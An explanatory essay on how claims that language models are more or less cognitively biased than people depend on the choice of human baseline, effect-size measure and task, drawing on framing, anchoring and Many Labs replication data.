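# Choosing the human baseline: why claims that AI is more or less biased than people depend on which people, which task and which measure

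## What it takes to say that a model is more biased than people

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a stated norm, for instance the norm that a choice should not depend on how the options are worded. Psychologists measure such biases in people with short written problems. Researchers now give the same problems to language models, and many of these studies conclude that the model is more biased than people, less biased, or about the same. The model's result comes from the study's own experiment, but the human result it is compared with, called the human baseline, may come from a new sample, a famous old paper or an average over many studies. These baselines can differ enough to change the conclusion.

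Someone deciding whether to hand a judgement over to a model needs to know whether the model would do worse than whoever makes that judgement now. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives decision support and software agents that carry out multi-step plans as reasons for studying how models handle risk. But a model with much smaller biases than people is a worse tool for researchers who want to predict what people will do.

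### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. In this version, 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The first programme, whose outcome was certain, was chosen by 72% of the first group and 22% of the second.

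Most bias experiments on people or models follow this pattern. The experimenter changes something that ought not to matter, here the wording, and compares the answers under the two conditions. The disease problem is the standard task, or paradigm, for one bias, the framing effect. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a person may reasonably choose either the certainty or the gamble. The norm is that both groups should choose the certainty at the same rate, apart from chance variation, so only a difference between the groups can violate it.

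The norm holds only if the two texts mean the same thing. Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical". Chandramouli and Gernand, who ran a version of the problem on models in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), are less sure, because one text gives only the number saved while the other states that 400 people will die. A reader who takes "200 people will be saved" to leave the fate of the other 400 open can answer the two problems differently without being inconsistent. Small edits to the text could therefore matter, and later experimenters have made some. When Klein and colleagues reran the problem in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), they replaced the United States with the participants' own country and dropped the word "Asian" from "an unusual Asian disease".

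### Putting a size on the effect

The simplest measure is the raw shift, the difference between the two conditions in the task's own units. For the original disease problem it is 72 minus 22, or 50 percentage points.

Raw shifts do not compare well across tasks. A shift of 50 points in choices and a shift of 300 metres in guesses about the height of a mountain have no common unit. Researchers therefore often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the responses. For the mountain this is easy to compute. For a choice between two programmes it takes an extra assumption, because a yes-or-no answer has no natural scale on which to measure spread. The usual way round this is to suppose that each person has some underlying leaning towards the sure option, that these leanings follow a particular bell-shaped curve (the logistic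 distribution), and that people choose the sure option when their leaning passes some threshold. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The odds of choosing the sure option are 0.72/0.28 = 2.57 when the text speaks of lives saved, and 0.22/0.78 = 0.28 when it speaks of deaths.
- The ratio of the two odds is 9.1, and its natural logarithm is 2.21.
- The standard deviation of the logistic curve is π/√3, or 1.81, and 2.21/1.81 gives d = 1.22.

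Other conversions give somewhat different values. The same percentages give 1.36 if a normal curve replaces the logistic one, and 1.16 if the choices are coded as 0 and 1 and the difference between the group averages is divided by the ordinary standard deviation. Cohen's h, a related measure for comparing two percentages, gives 1.05. *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios*, a guide to statistical software, shows that the conversion from an odds ratio can also take into account the base rate (how common the answer is in one of the groups), which changes the result too. A gap of 0.3 between a model and a human baseline could therefore arise just because two teams used different formulas.

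The original d is also subject to sampling error. With about 150 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.5.

### Why there is no single human effect

That interval covers only the luck of the draw in one experiment. If another laboratory runs the disease problem on other people, or with slightly different text, the effect it is estimating may itself be larger or smaller. Meta-analysis, the statistical summary of many studies of one effect, usually handles this with a random-effects model. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, training material from an organisation that reviews medical evidence, writes it in one line:

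$$y_i = \mu + u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the effect observed in study $i$, $\mu$ is the average true effect over all studies, $u_i$ is the difference between the true effect in study $i$ and that average, and $\varepsilon_i$ is sampling error. A larger sample shrinks $\varepsilon_i$ but does not change $u_i$.

Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of the $u_i$, so it measures how far true effects spread from study to study, in the same units as the effect. This spread is what statisticians mean by heterogeneity. If a bias has an average d of 0.6 and a tau of 0.2, about 95% of true effects lie between 0.2 and 1.0. A model with a d of 0.8 would then be "more biased than people" on average while being less biased than people in a fair number of perfectly good studies. (A prediction interval turns this idea into a range for the next human study.)

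Papers more often quote two other statistics. Q adds up the squared distances of the study results from their pooled average, each divided by that study's squared standard error, and a test then shows whether the total is larger than sampling error alone would produce. As Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, this test often misses real variation when studies are few or small, and with very many studies it can pick up variation too slight to matter. I-squared is the percentage of the variability in observed results that comes from true differences and not from sampling error:

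$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where σ is the typical standard error of a study. Readers often take a high I-squared to mean that true effects vary a lot, and it doesn't mean that. Keep tau at 0.2. If the studies are small, with standard errors of 0.3, I-squared is 31%. If they are large, with standard errors of 0.05, it is 94%. On the rough guide that Deeks and colleagues offer (with a warning about such thresholds), the first value "might not be important" and the second is "considerable". The true effects have exactly the same spread in both cases.

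Tau is the number to look for when placing a model among human results, but meta-analyses often don't report it. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only about 26% of the meta-analyses it examined reported tau or its square.

*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) separates three sources of the spread: the population a study samples, the design of the study, and the analysis. It uses projects, mostly in psychology, that varied one of these and held the others fixed. The median tau, in units of d, was 0.06 when only the population varied and 0.23 when only the design did. The analysis figures could not be put on the same scale, but relative to sampling error the analyst's choices mattered about as much as the design. The design figure is rough, since it rests on 11 estimates from two papers,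 but it suggests that someone choosing a human baseline should worry at least as much about the task as about the people.

A moderator is a feature of the people or the task, such as the complexity of a dialogue, that changes the size of an effect. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that on one framing task, the human effect (Cohen's h) was 0.225 after a simple dialogue and 0.567 after a complex one. On another framing task, complexity made people less biased. A model with an effect of 0.4 on the first task would be more biased than people who had a simple dialogue and less biased than people who had a complex one.

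### What goes into the comparison

To say that a model is more biased than people is to make a claim about a difference between two estimates:

$$D = d_{\text{model}} - d_{\text{human}}$$

The model estimate and the human estimate each have their own error. Running a model ten thousand times can make its sampling error almost vanish, but it doesn't make the human estimate any more certain, so the comparison can look more precise than it is. If the human estimate comes from one study and the claim is about people in general, the error should also include tau. The original disease result has a standard error of about 0.15. Adding the median population and design values from Holzmeister and colleagues raises it to about 0.28. Those medians come from other effects, so this only indicates the scale of the problem.

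The comparison also depends on the choice of people, task materials, measure, source of the human number, model and prompt, and Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment shows how much each can matter. They gave six models from 2024 and 2025 four problems built like the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. When the models saw only the problem, their raw shifts ranged from 27 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). The human participants were 198 students at Pennsylvania State University, who could also open cards with further facts about the options. Their shift was 19 points in decisions where they opened at most one card.

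These results do not show that all six models are more biased than people, and the paper rightly avoids comparing the sizes of the effects directly. The students always read about the outbreak and the fund first, worded as gains, and about the storm and the wildfire last, worded as losses. The students' 19-point difference therefore mixes the effect of wording with the effects of topic and order, whereas the models saw every topic in both wordings.

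If the human baseline is instead the 50 points from the original 1981 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o (41 points) count as less biased than people, while the other four models still count as more biased. The 1981 figure isn't the correct baseline either, since it comes from a single problem that students answered in a classroom more than forty years ago.

The choice of measure can also change how a model compares with people. Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four cards before choosing. Over all the wordings they tried, Gemini's raw shift fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 points with four, but its estimated odds ratio hardly changed and converts to a d of about 1.2 in both cases. With cards, Gemini chose the sure option almost every time under either wording, and when percentages are close to 100, a difference of a few points changes the odds a lot. So with four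 cards, Gemini looks far less biased than the 1981 students on the raw shift (8 points against 50) but about equally biased on d.

A model's result can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each problem with the same numbers and the same gain or loss wording. Without cards, the shift differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The largest difference was as big as the entire original human effect. Chandramouli and Gernand advise anyone using a model for decisions to test that particular model and prompt, with the question worded more than one way.

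The choice of model may matter most. Ge and colleagues gave choices between gambles to 20 models and to 360 people recruited through Prolific, an online pool of paid study participants. Conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, were highly sensitive to whether the text described gains or losses. Reasoning models were not, and people were much closer to the reasoning models. In this experiment, the claim that AI is more prone to framing than people fits only the conversational models.

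### Same bias, larger bias, more errors

The phrases "biased like people" and "more biased than people" are often used for three different claims. The weakest is that a model shows the same bias as people, meaning that its answers shift in the same direction as theirs, by more than chance. Testing this claim requires only a rough human baseline, because only the direction of the human shift matters. All six of Chandramouli and Gernand's models meet this standard when they are given only the problem.

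The claim that a model shows a larger bias than people is a claim about D, and it requires everything in the previous section to be in order. Writers easily move from the first claim to this one. *CogBias* (2026), in one sentence about two earlier studies, reports framing effects "comparable to humans" and then "amplified" sensitivity in some models. "Comparable" could mean the same direction or a similar size, and "amplified" has no meaning unless the sentence specifies which human figure was exceeded.

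The claim that a model makes more errors is a different one, about how often its answers are wrong or fit a biased pattern. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. This rate can't be converted into an effect size without more information. Suppose someone scored the disease problem this way, counting the sure option as bias-consistent when the text speaks of lives saved and the gamble when it speaks of deaths. With groups of equal size, the rate would be 50% plus half the raw shift, so the 1981 students would score 75%. A model that always chose the sure option, or chose at random, would score 50% despite showing no framing effect.

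Even within one study, people can look biased on one kind of measure and much less so on the other. Ge and colleagues also compared people and models with an idealised agent that always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. The reasoning models' choices correlated with that agent's at 0.86 or above, while people's correlated at only 0.14. Ge and colleagues think the human correlation was so low probably because they picked gambles on which people are known to depart from the payoff rule. Yet the same people, like the reasoning models, were not much swayed by whether the options were worded as gains or losses. The conversational models' sensitivity to wording did not make them good stand-ins for people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched human choices most closely, with a correlation of only 0.42.

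## Where published comparisons of models and people get their human numbers

Ge and colleagues could compare models with people directly because they gave gambles to both. Many teams have no human sample of their own. Some take the human answer from a famous paper, some reuse data from an earlier experiment, and others only check whether a model's answers move in the direction psychologists expect of people. This choice determines whether a team can claim only that a model has the same bias as people or also that the model's bias is larger.

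### The majority answer in a classic experiment

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from the psychology literature to 12 models from 2023 and 2024. They tested three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta: a large recent model, a smaller recent one and a predecessor. Six questions concern preferences, such as how someone weighs a gamble against a sure sum, and ten concern beliefs, such as how someone estimates a probability. Each model answered each question 100 times, for 19,200 answers in all.

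One of the preference questions, from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, has two scenarios. In the first, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer the same final sums, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

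Bini and colleagues call a model's answer human-like if it makes that pair of choices and rational if it takes the certain option both times. Everything else is "other". (That includes gambling both times, which is odd, since a person who likes risk could do so with perfect consistency.)

Bini and colleagues report that on preferences, "responses become more human-like as models become more advanced or larger". Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, responses became less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. They suspect that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help it find the correct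 answer where there is one.

A forecasting task from a more recent economics experiment gave a similar result for beliefs. People who see past values of a random series tend to predict as if each value carried over to the next more strongly than it does. The smaller models made the same mistake, and the larger ones came close to the true strength.

For each of the 16 questions, though, the human baseline is only the most common answer. Suppose 60% of people take the certain $500 in the first scenario and 60% gamble in the second. Both are majority choices, but as few as 20% of people may have made both. If only 20% did, a model that made both choices every time would be far more biased than people, yet Bini and colleagues would record it only as human-like. Their result is good evidence that the larger models shared several human biases in preferences, but it doesn't show whether the models'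 biases were stronger or weaker than people's.

### Human data from an earlier experiment

A team that reuses another team's data has the individual human answers and can measure how large the effect was in people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) did this for judgements about causes. Its tasks all involve two independent causes of one effect, just as rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn. If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain seem less likely. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people tend to do too little of it. People also tend to treat independent causes as if they were correlated, so learning about the sprinkler changes their estimate of rain even when they don't know whether the lawn is wet.

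Dettki and colleagues measured explaining away as

$$EA = \Pr(C_1 \mid E, \text{not } C_2) - \Pr(C_1 \mid E, C_2)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the causes and $E$ is the effect. For people the difference was about 0.1, so hearing that the other cause was present lowered their estimate by about ten percentage points. For most of the more than 20 models it was much larger. Most models also kept the two causes independent, as they should. The paper concludes that most models "do not mirror the characteristic human collider biases", a collider being the name for this arrangement of causes.

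The human answers came from 48 undergraduates at New York University who had taken part in an experiment that Rehder and Waldmann published in 2017. They answered 11 kinds of question set in stories about sociology, the weather or the economy. Dettki and colleagues gave the models those 11 tasks in eight versions, which varied in whether random strings replaced the key terms, whether irrelevant text was added, and whether the model was asked to answer immediately or reason step by step. The students had seen only the original stories, so when the paper compares their answers with those of a model that read random strings and filler text, it is comparing results from different tasks.

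The finding about independent causes is firmer than the one about explaining away, because the correct difference there is zero. The correct amount of explaining away depends on how common and how strong each cause is, and the tasks deliberately omit this information, so a model with a larger difference than the students is not necessarily closer to the right answer. A 2025 paper on four models had already used the same 48 students as its baseline, so agreement between the two papers provides no new evidence about people.

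Some researchers reuse an earlier study's materials as well as its data. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet ethical dilemmas from earlier human studies with the original wording, options and rating scale. This removes differences in the text, but the human answers still come from people another team recruited at another time.

#### The hiring game

In July 2026 the news site Gizmodo published Yildirim's *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, with a subheading that described language models as "more likely to develop biases than humans". The article is based on an experiment in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also took its human data from earlier work.

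The player advises the mayor of an invented city on 40 hires. Each round has one vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player picks an applicant, learns whether the hire worked out, and earns a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. A player who sees a Tufa succeed as a doctor may keep choosing Tufas as doctors, and by the end the groups hold different kinds of jobs only because of early luck.

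Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four types and measured how unevenly each group was spread over them. Their stratification index is 0 if every group's hires are split equally among the four types and 2 if each group works in only one. Choosing applicants at random gives about 0.25, because each group gets only around ten hires, which never split perfectly evenly. Human players scored 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.89. The newest models, one from each family, averaged 1.39, roughly the score if each group gets 85% of its hires in one type of job and 15% in another. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. The lowest score among these newer models was 0.89, for Qwen 2.5-72B with step-by-step reasoning, and its confidence interval included the human score. Each model played 30 games with each style of prompt, and different groups ended up in different jobs from game to game, so the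 models were not just repeating associations with the invented names from their training data.

The human players came from *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025). Bai and colleagues recruited online workers through CloudResearch, a panel company, from the part of its pool that it rates as high quality. The workers were adults with English as their first language. Their average age was 40, 74% were White and 75% had some college education or a bachelor's degree. They earned real money for good hires. The experiment had 1,310 participants, but some only watched the mayor choose at random, so fewer made their own hires. Bai and Griffiths also co-wrote the model study, which makes it more likely that the models played the same game as the people.

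On this game, the newer models of 2025 stratified more than the online workers, but this was not true of AI in general. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered directly, which Wu and colleagues report was more than eight times the score of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku must therefore have scored below 0.23, far less than people and about the same as random choice. The results also depended on the instructions. When the mayor offered a bonus for variety in hiring, nearly all the models except Gemini stratified less than people with the same incentive.

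Whether a score of 1.8 counts as bias also depends on the norm. It is a serious failure of equal treatment, but it isn't an error if the goal is to earn points, which is what the instructions ask for. With a 90% success rate, a player who sticks with whichever group succeeded last loses almost no points. Bai and colleagues simulated players that used a well-known method for balancing new options against proven ones, and those players also sorted the groups into different jobs.

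### People tested for the comparison

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) collected their own human answers for *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set costs and benefits against moral rules. The participants probably came from Prolific, the panel that Ge and colleagues used, because Prolific's catalogue of publications includes the paper. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Cheung and colleagues asked them either to give advice or to answer as a research participant would.

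The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest was at stake. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Cheung and colleagues found this again in a preregistered second study with 490 participants. In that study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, while people did not. A model with this tendency tends to answer "no" to both "Should I continue?" and "Should I stop?", although anyone with a settled view would give opposite answers.

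"Amplified" therefore describes only part of the result. The models showed a stronger version of people's omission bias, but their tendency to say "no" was a new bias, because the participants lacked it. The abstract of the earlier version makes this distinction, but neither title does. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed strong omission and yes–no biases in a set of more natural dilemmas, and the human participants did not. If so, the human omission bias depended on which dilemmas people read, and in the more natural set the models were more biased than people but were not amplifying a human bias.

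A new human sample can also serve as the norm. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer an item when another model has written the pitch for it. Such a preference would be hard to call a bias without human choices for comparison, because the model's pitch might simply be better. Laurito and colleagues therefore also asked people to choose, and found that models favoured the model-written pitches more often than people did.

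Of these sources, a new sample gives the most direct estimate of how the model's effect differs from the human one, because the researchers control what both the model and the people read. But it still covers only one group of people and one set of materials. A meta-analysis would average over many groups, but none of the teams described so far, including Cheung and colleagues, took their human figure from a meta-analysis.

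### No people, only an expected direction

The study by Knipper and colleagues of how often models give bias-consistent answers is by far the largest of these, but it includes no human figure. The team wrote 220 scenario templates with psychologists, filled each in 25 ways, and wrote every resulting scenario at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts. They collected 2,887,500 responses from 45 models, 20 of which they ran at several randomness settings.

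Because the scenarios are new, no earlier experiment can supply human answers to them either. Knipper and colleagues illustrate one bias with a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count choosing the certain 100 as biased. A model that takes the certain coins half the time is less biased than people if 70% of people would take them, but more biased if only 30% would. Collecting millions more responses from models would not show which is true. The data do support comparisons between models and between prompts. More detailed prompts, for example, reduced most biases but increased the tendency to blame a person's character for what circumstances had caused.

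*CogBias* measures three models against computable answers or chance. On survey-style questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance. That is a clear bias, but comparing the models with people would require knowing how often people pick the first option on the same questions.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, keeps one piece of information about people, the direction in which a bias is supposed to push them. The study tests whether models become less biased when they reason for longer. Kraishan took 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases, from a benchmark of 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen answered them in 12,350 calls, with limits on reasoning that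 ranged from none allowed to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each scenario has a control version and a version with the biasing feature, and the score is

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers with and without the biasing feature, $n$ is the number of points on the answer scale, and $k$ is +1 or −1. The score depends on people only through $k$, which makes it positive when the model's answers shift in what Kraishan calls the "human direction".

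The mean score was negative for every model at every reasoning limit, between −0.23 and −0.10. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, went in the human direction, with a mean of +0.163 (about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale). Framing was clearly reversed at −0.336. Loss aversion averaged −0.586, but results varied so much across its five scenarios that the interval just reaches zero. Escalation of commitment and confirmation bias were negative in all seven models but not statistically reliable, and availability was close to zero. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of any bias. The reasoning models were also no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models hardly reacted to whether choices were worded as gains or losses.

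These models may really lean the opposite way from people, or the scenarios may be unusual. Kraishan argues that chance in the choice of scenarios would not produce the same sign in all seven models. But all seven answered the same five scenarios for each bias, so a quirk in those scenarios could easily push every model the same way. Kraishan also notes that someone who maximised expected value would produce the loss-aversion reversal, which suggests that the two versions of those scenarios differ in more than an irrelevant feature. Giving the same 30 scenarios to a few hundred people would largely settle the question. If their answers also moved against the "human direction", the scenarios would explain the reversal.

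The d of 1.89 that Kraishan reports for anchoring can't be compared with a human effect size either. It divides the average score by the spread of scores across 85 combinations of model, reasoning limit and scenario, not by the spread of individual responses. It is large because the combinations gave similar scores, and it would still be large if they all showed the same small shift.

### The claim that models amplify human bias

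In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) conclude from this kind of research that models are "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias". They say studies "typically" find larger effects in models than in the training data or the people who produced it. Their commentary is mainly about social bias, but they say models also often exaggerate human biases on the classic tasks of cognitive psychology.

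Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five papers for the general claim, and the human comparison differs between them. One is the moral-dilemma study by Cheung and colleagues, which has a proper human sample. Another concerns stereotypes in the output of image generators. A third found that models make harsher decisions about speakers of African American English. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the stereotypes behind those decisions as more negative than anything people today willingly say. This compares hidden bias in models with the bias people openly admit, although they themselves stress that people's hidden and open attitudes differ.

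Lehr and Banaji co-wrote the remaining two papers. One, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026), reports 13 experiments with four models and nearly 8,000 trials. GPT-4o consistently judged people's competence and trustworthiness from their faces. As the title indicates, its main question was whether models share this human error, not whether they amplify it.

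For cognitive biases, "typically" overstates the evidence. Most of the models Dettki and colleagues tested lacked the two human errors in causal judgement, and the larger models Bini and colleagues tested mostly gave correct answers to belief questions that people get wrong. The commentary also says that many biases grow with each generation of models. Results from the hiring game support that claim, but those from the belief questions show the opposite. Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public registry of model biases, in which independent auditors would run a shared set of tests. The registry could track whether models are getting better or worse without human data, but to show amplification it would need results from people who took the same tests.

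### How benchmark papers describe the people they tested

Even a paper that reports a human score may leave out how the people were tested. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked this for 101 papers that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. These tests measure accuracy rather than cognitive bias, but researchers use the human scores in the same way, to call a model "near human" or "superhuman". Of these papers, 52 report no human baseline. Among the 49 that do, 28 leave out how many people took part. Only one paper gives a time limit for participants, and only one gives the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original testing may have been careful, but nobody can reconstruct it from the papers.

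They then measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of the tests and 153 participants, most of them from Prolific. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question answered 66.9% correctly, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked answered 81.0% correctly. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second.

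The published human accuracy on V\*, a test of fine visual detail, is 98.95%. Participants in a study by Kang and colleagues reached 60.6% at best, even though they had only two answers to choose from. The two figures don't cover exactly the same questions, and participants in Kang and colleagues' study could not zoom in, so some small objects may have been impossible to make out on their screens.

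## What happened to the human effects when many laboratories repeated them

Many comparisons take their human figure from one classic experiment, such as the 1981 disease problem, in which wording shifted people's choices by 50 percentage points. Psychologists have since repeated some of these experiments in dozens of laboratories at once. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original experiments, some disappeared, and a few, including anchoring, were larger.

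### One protocol, many samples

A single repetition can't show why its result differs from the original. Suppose a famous study found an effect of d = 1.2, and a laboratory that repeats it finds 0.5. The original figure may be too high for people in general, both figures may be right because the two groups of people differ, or the second laboratory may have got a low result by chance.

In a multi-site replication, a central team fixes the materials and procedure in advance, and many laboratories run the study on their own participants. The pooled average gives a precise estimate of the typical effect. Tau measures how much the sites vary around that average after removing sampling error. If the original figure was too high for everyone, the sites' results cluster around a lower value and few reach the original. Results spread out more if the effect differs between groups of people, and some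 should then be close to the original figure.

Seeing the difference takes many sites, because one site's result is very noisy. With 80 participants split into two groups, the standard error of d is about 0.22. Even if the true effect were 0.6 everywhere, individual sites would report effects from about 0.2 to 1.0.

Every laboratory in a multi-site replication uses the same protocol, so a fault in the protocol would weaken the effect at every site. The results would then look the same as if the original study had overestimated the effect.

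### Many Labs 1

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes the first Many Labs project, which tested 13 effects on 6,344 people. Of the 36 samples, 25 were from the United States. In all, 27 samples took part in a laboratory and nine online. Each team had to recruit at least 80 people, follow the protocol as written and post a video simulation of its procedure.

Ten effects replicated consistently. An eleventh, that imagining contact with a member of another group reduces prejudice, received weak support. The last two, that people's political attitudes shift when they see an American flag or when they see banknotes, failed to replicate. For all three weak or failed effects, the original result was larger than in any of the 36 samples, which suggests that the original figures were too high for people in general.

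Three of the 13 effects are judgement biases of the kind researchers test in models. The effect in the disease problem shrank from a d of 1.22, converted from the 1981 percentages, to an average of 0.66 over the 36 samples, calculated with the same type of conversion.

In the sunk-cost task, people imagine holding a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day and rate how likely they are to go. Whether they paid for the ticket shouldn't matter, since the money is gone whether or not they go. In the original study, people who had paid were only marginally more likely to go. The effect was small but consistent in the replications, with an average effect size of 0.29.

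Anchoring effects were larger in the replication than in the original study. Participants estimated a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest, after seeing a number that was clearly too high or too low. The average effects for the four questions ranged from 1.21 to 2.53, and *Investigating Variation in Replicability* concludes that the original study had underestimated the effect. Some of the increase may come from a change in procedure, because the original participants judged whether the true value was above or below the number before estimating it, while the replication participants were given the number and asked only for an estimate. The original figure was also an average over all the study's topics, so it isn't a baseline for any one question.

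*Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) calculated tau, the standard deviation of the true effects across the 36 samples. The last column of the table below gives the range within two taus of the average effect.

| Task in Many Labs 1 | Average d | Tau | Range of most true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
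| Anchoring: babies born per day in the US | 2.53 | 0.30 | 1.9 to 3.1 |
| Anchoring: height of Mount Everest | 2.41 | 0.69 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| Anchoring: population of Chicago | 2.00 | 0.36 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Anchoring: San Francisco to New York | 1.21 | 0.15 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Disease problem | 0.66 | 0.00 | about 0.7 |
| Sunk cost | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

On the Everest question, a model with a d of 1.5 would be far less biased than the average sample but more biased than some. The range may be wide because some samples knew more about the mountain than others.

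The disease problem is at the other extreme, with almost no measurable variation. But the 95% confidence interval for its tau extends to 0.2, and if tau were that high, the true effects would range from about 0.3 to 1.1. The 36 samples estimate the average effect quite well but leave much doubt about the spread.

### Many Labs 2

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated studies of 28 findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They divided the studies into two batches of about half an hour each, so participants in a typical sample completed about half of them. Reviewers approved the protocols before anyone collected data.

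When repeated, 15 of the 28 effects were statistically significant in the original direction. The median d was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications. Twenty-one effects were smaller than the originals, and nine went in the opposite direction, most of them by a trivial amount.

Small studies and selective publication would produce part of this drop. In one original experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, and the kiss was more popular when the prize was unlikely than when it was certain. With 20 people in each group, a difference is significant only if d is at least about 0.64. If journals mostly print significant results, most published studies of that size will have large estimates. The estimate was 0.74 in this experiment and −0.08 in the replication, which had 7,218 people.

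Klein and colleagues don't claim to know why any particular effect shrank, and they mention errors in their own replications as one possibility. Small samples can't explain every case. The original study of the trolley dilemma had 2,646 participants in the comparison that Many Labs 2 repeated. Of these, 89% thought it permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, while 11% thought it permissible to push a man in front of the train to save five. In the replication the figures were 71% and 17%, and the effect (d) fell from 2.50 to 1.35. The dilemma has become famous, and people who already knew it showed a smaller effect (1.20) than people who didn't (1.47), but both effects were far below 2.50.

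Two other findings resemble the biases in tests of language models. One comes from the same 1981 paper as the disease problem. People imagine buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and learn that a branch of the shop 20 minutes away sells one of them for $5 less. The trip saves $5 whichever item is discounted, but in the original study 68% said they would make it when the discount was on the cheap item and 29% when it was on the expensive one. The replication used a vase and a wall hanging at 2014 prices, and found 49% and 32%.

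Klein and colleagues report that this effect fell from d = 1.08 to d = 0.40, but the two values don't seem to come from the same formula. Their odds ratios are 4.96 for the original study and 2.06 for the replication. The logistic conversion gives a d of 0.40 for the replication, as listed, but 0.88 for the original. On this consistent scale, the effect still fell by a little over half.

The other finding, the less-is-better effect, replicated. People given a $45 scarf by a friend rated the friend as more generous than people given a $55 coat did, because the scarf was expensive for a scarf and the coat was cheap for a coat. The effect size (d) was 0.69 in the original study and 0.78 in the replication.

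#### How much the sites differed

Results for 11 of the 28 effects varied between samples more than sampling error would explain. Eight of those 11 were among the ten largest effects.

The vase problem was not one of the 11. Its effect was significant in 45% of the samples. The results varied about as much as they would if the true effect were the same everywhere and each sample were too small to detect it reliably, so the split doesn't show that some groups of people have the bias and others lack it. A team that tests a model alongside one small group of people could easily get either a significant or a nonsignificant "human" result.

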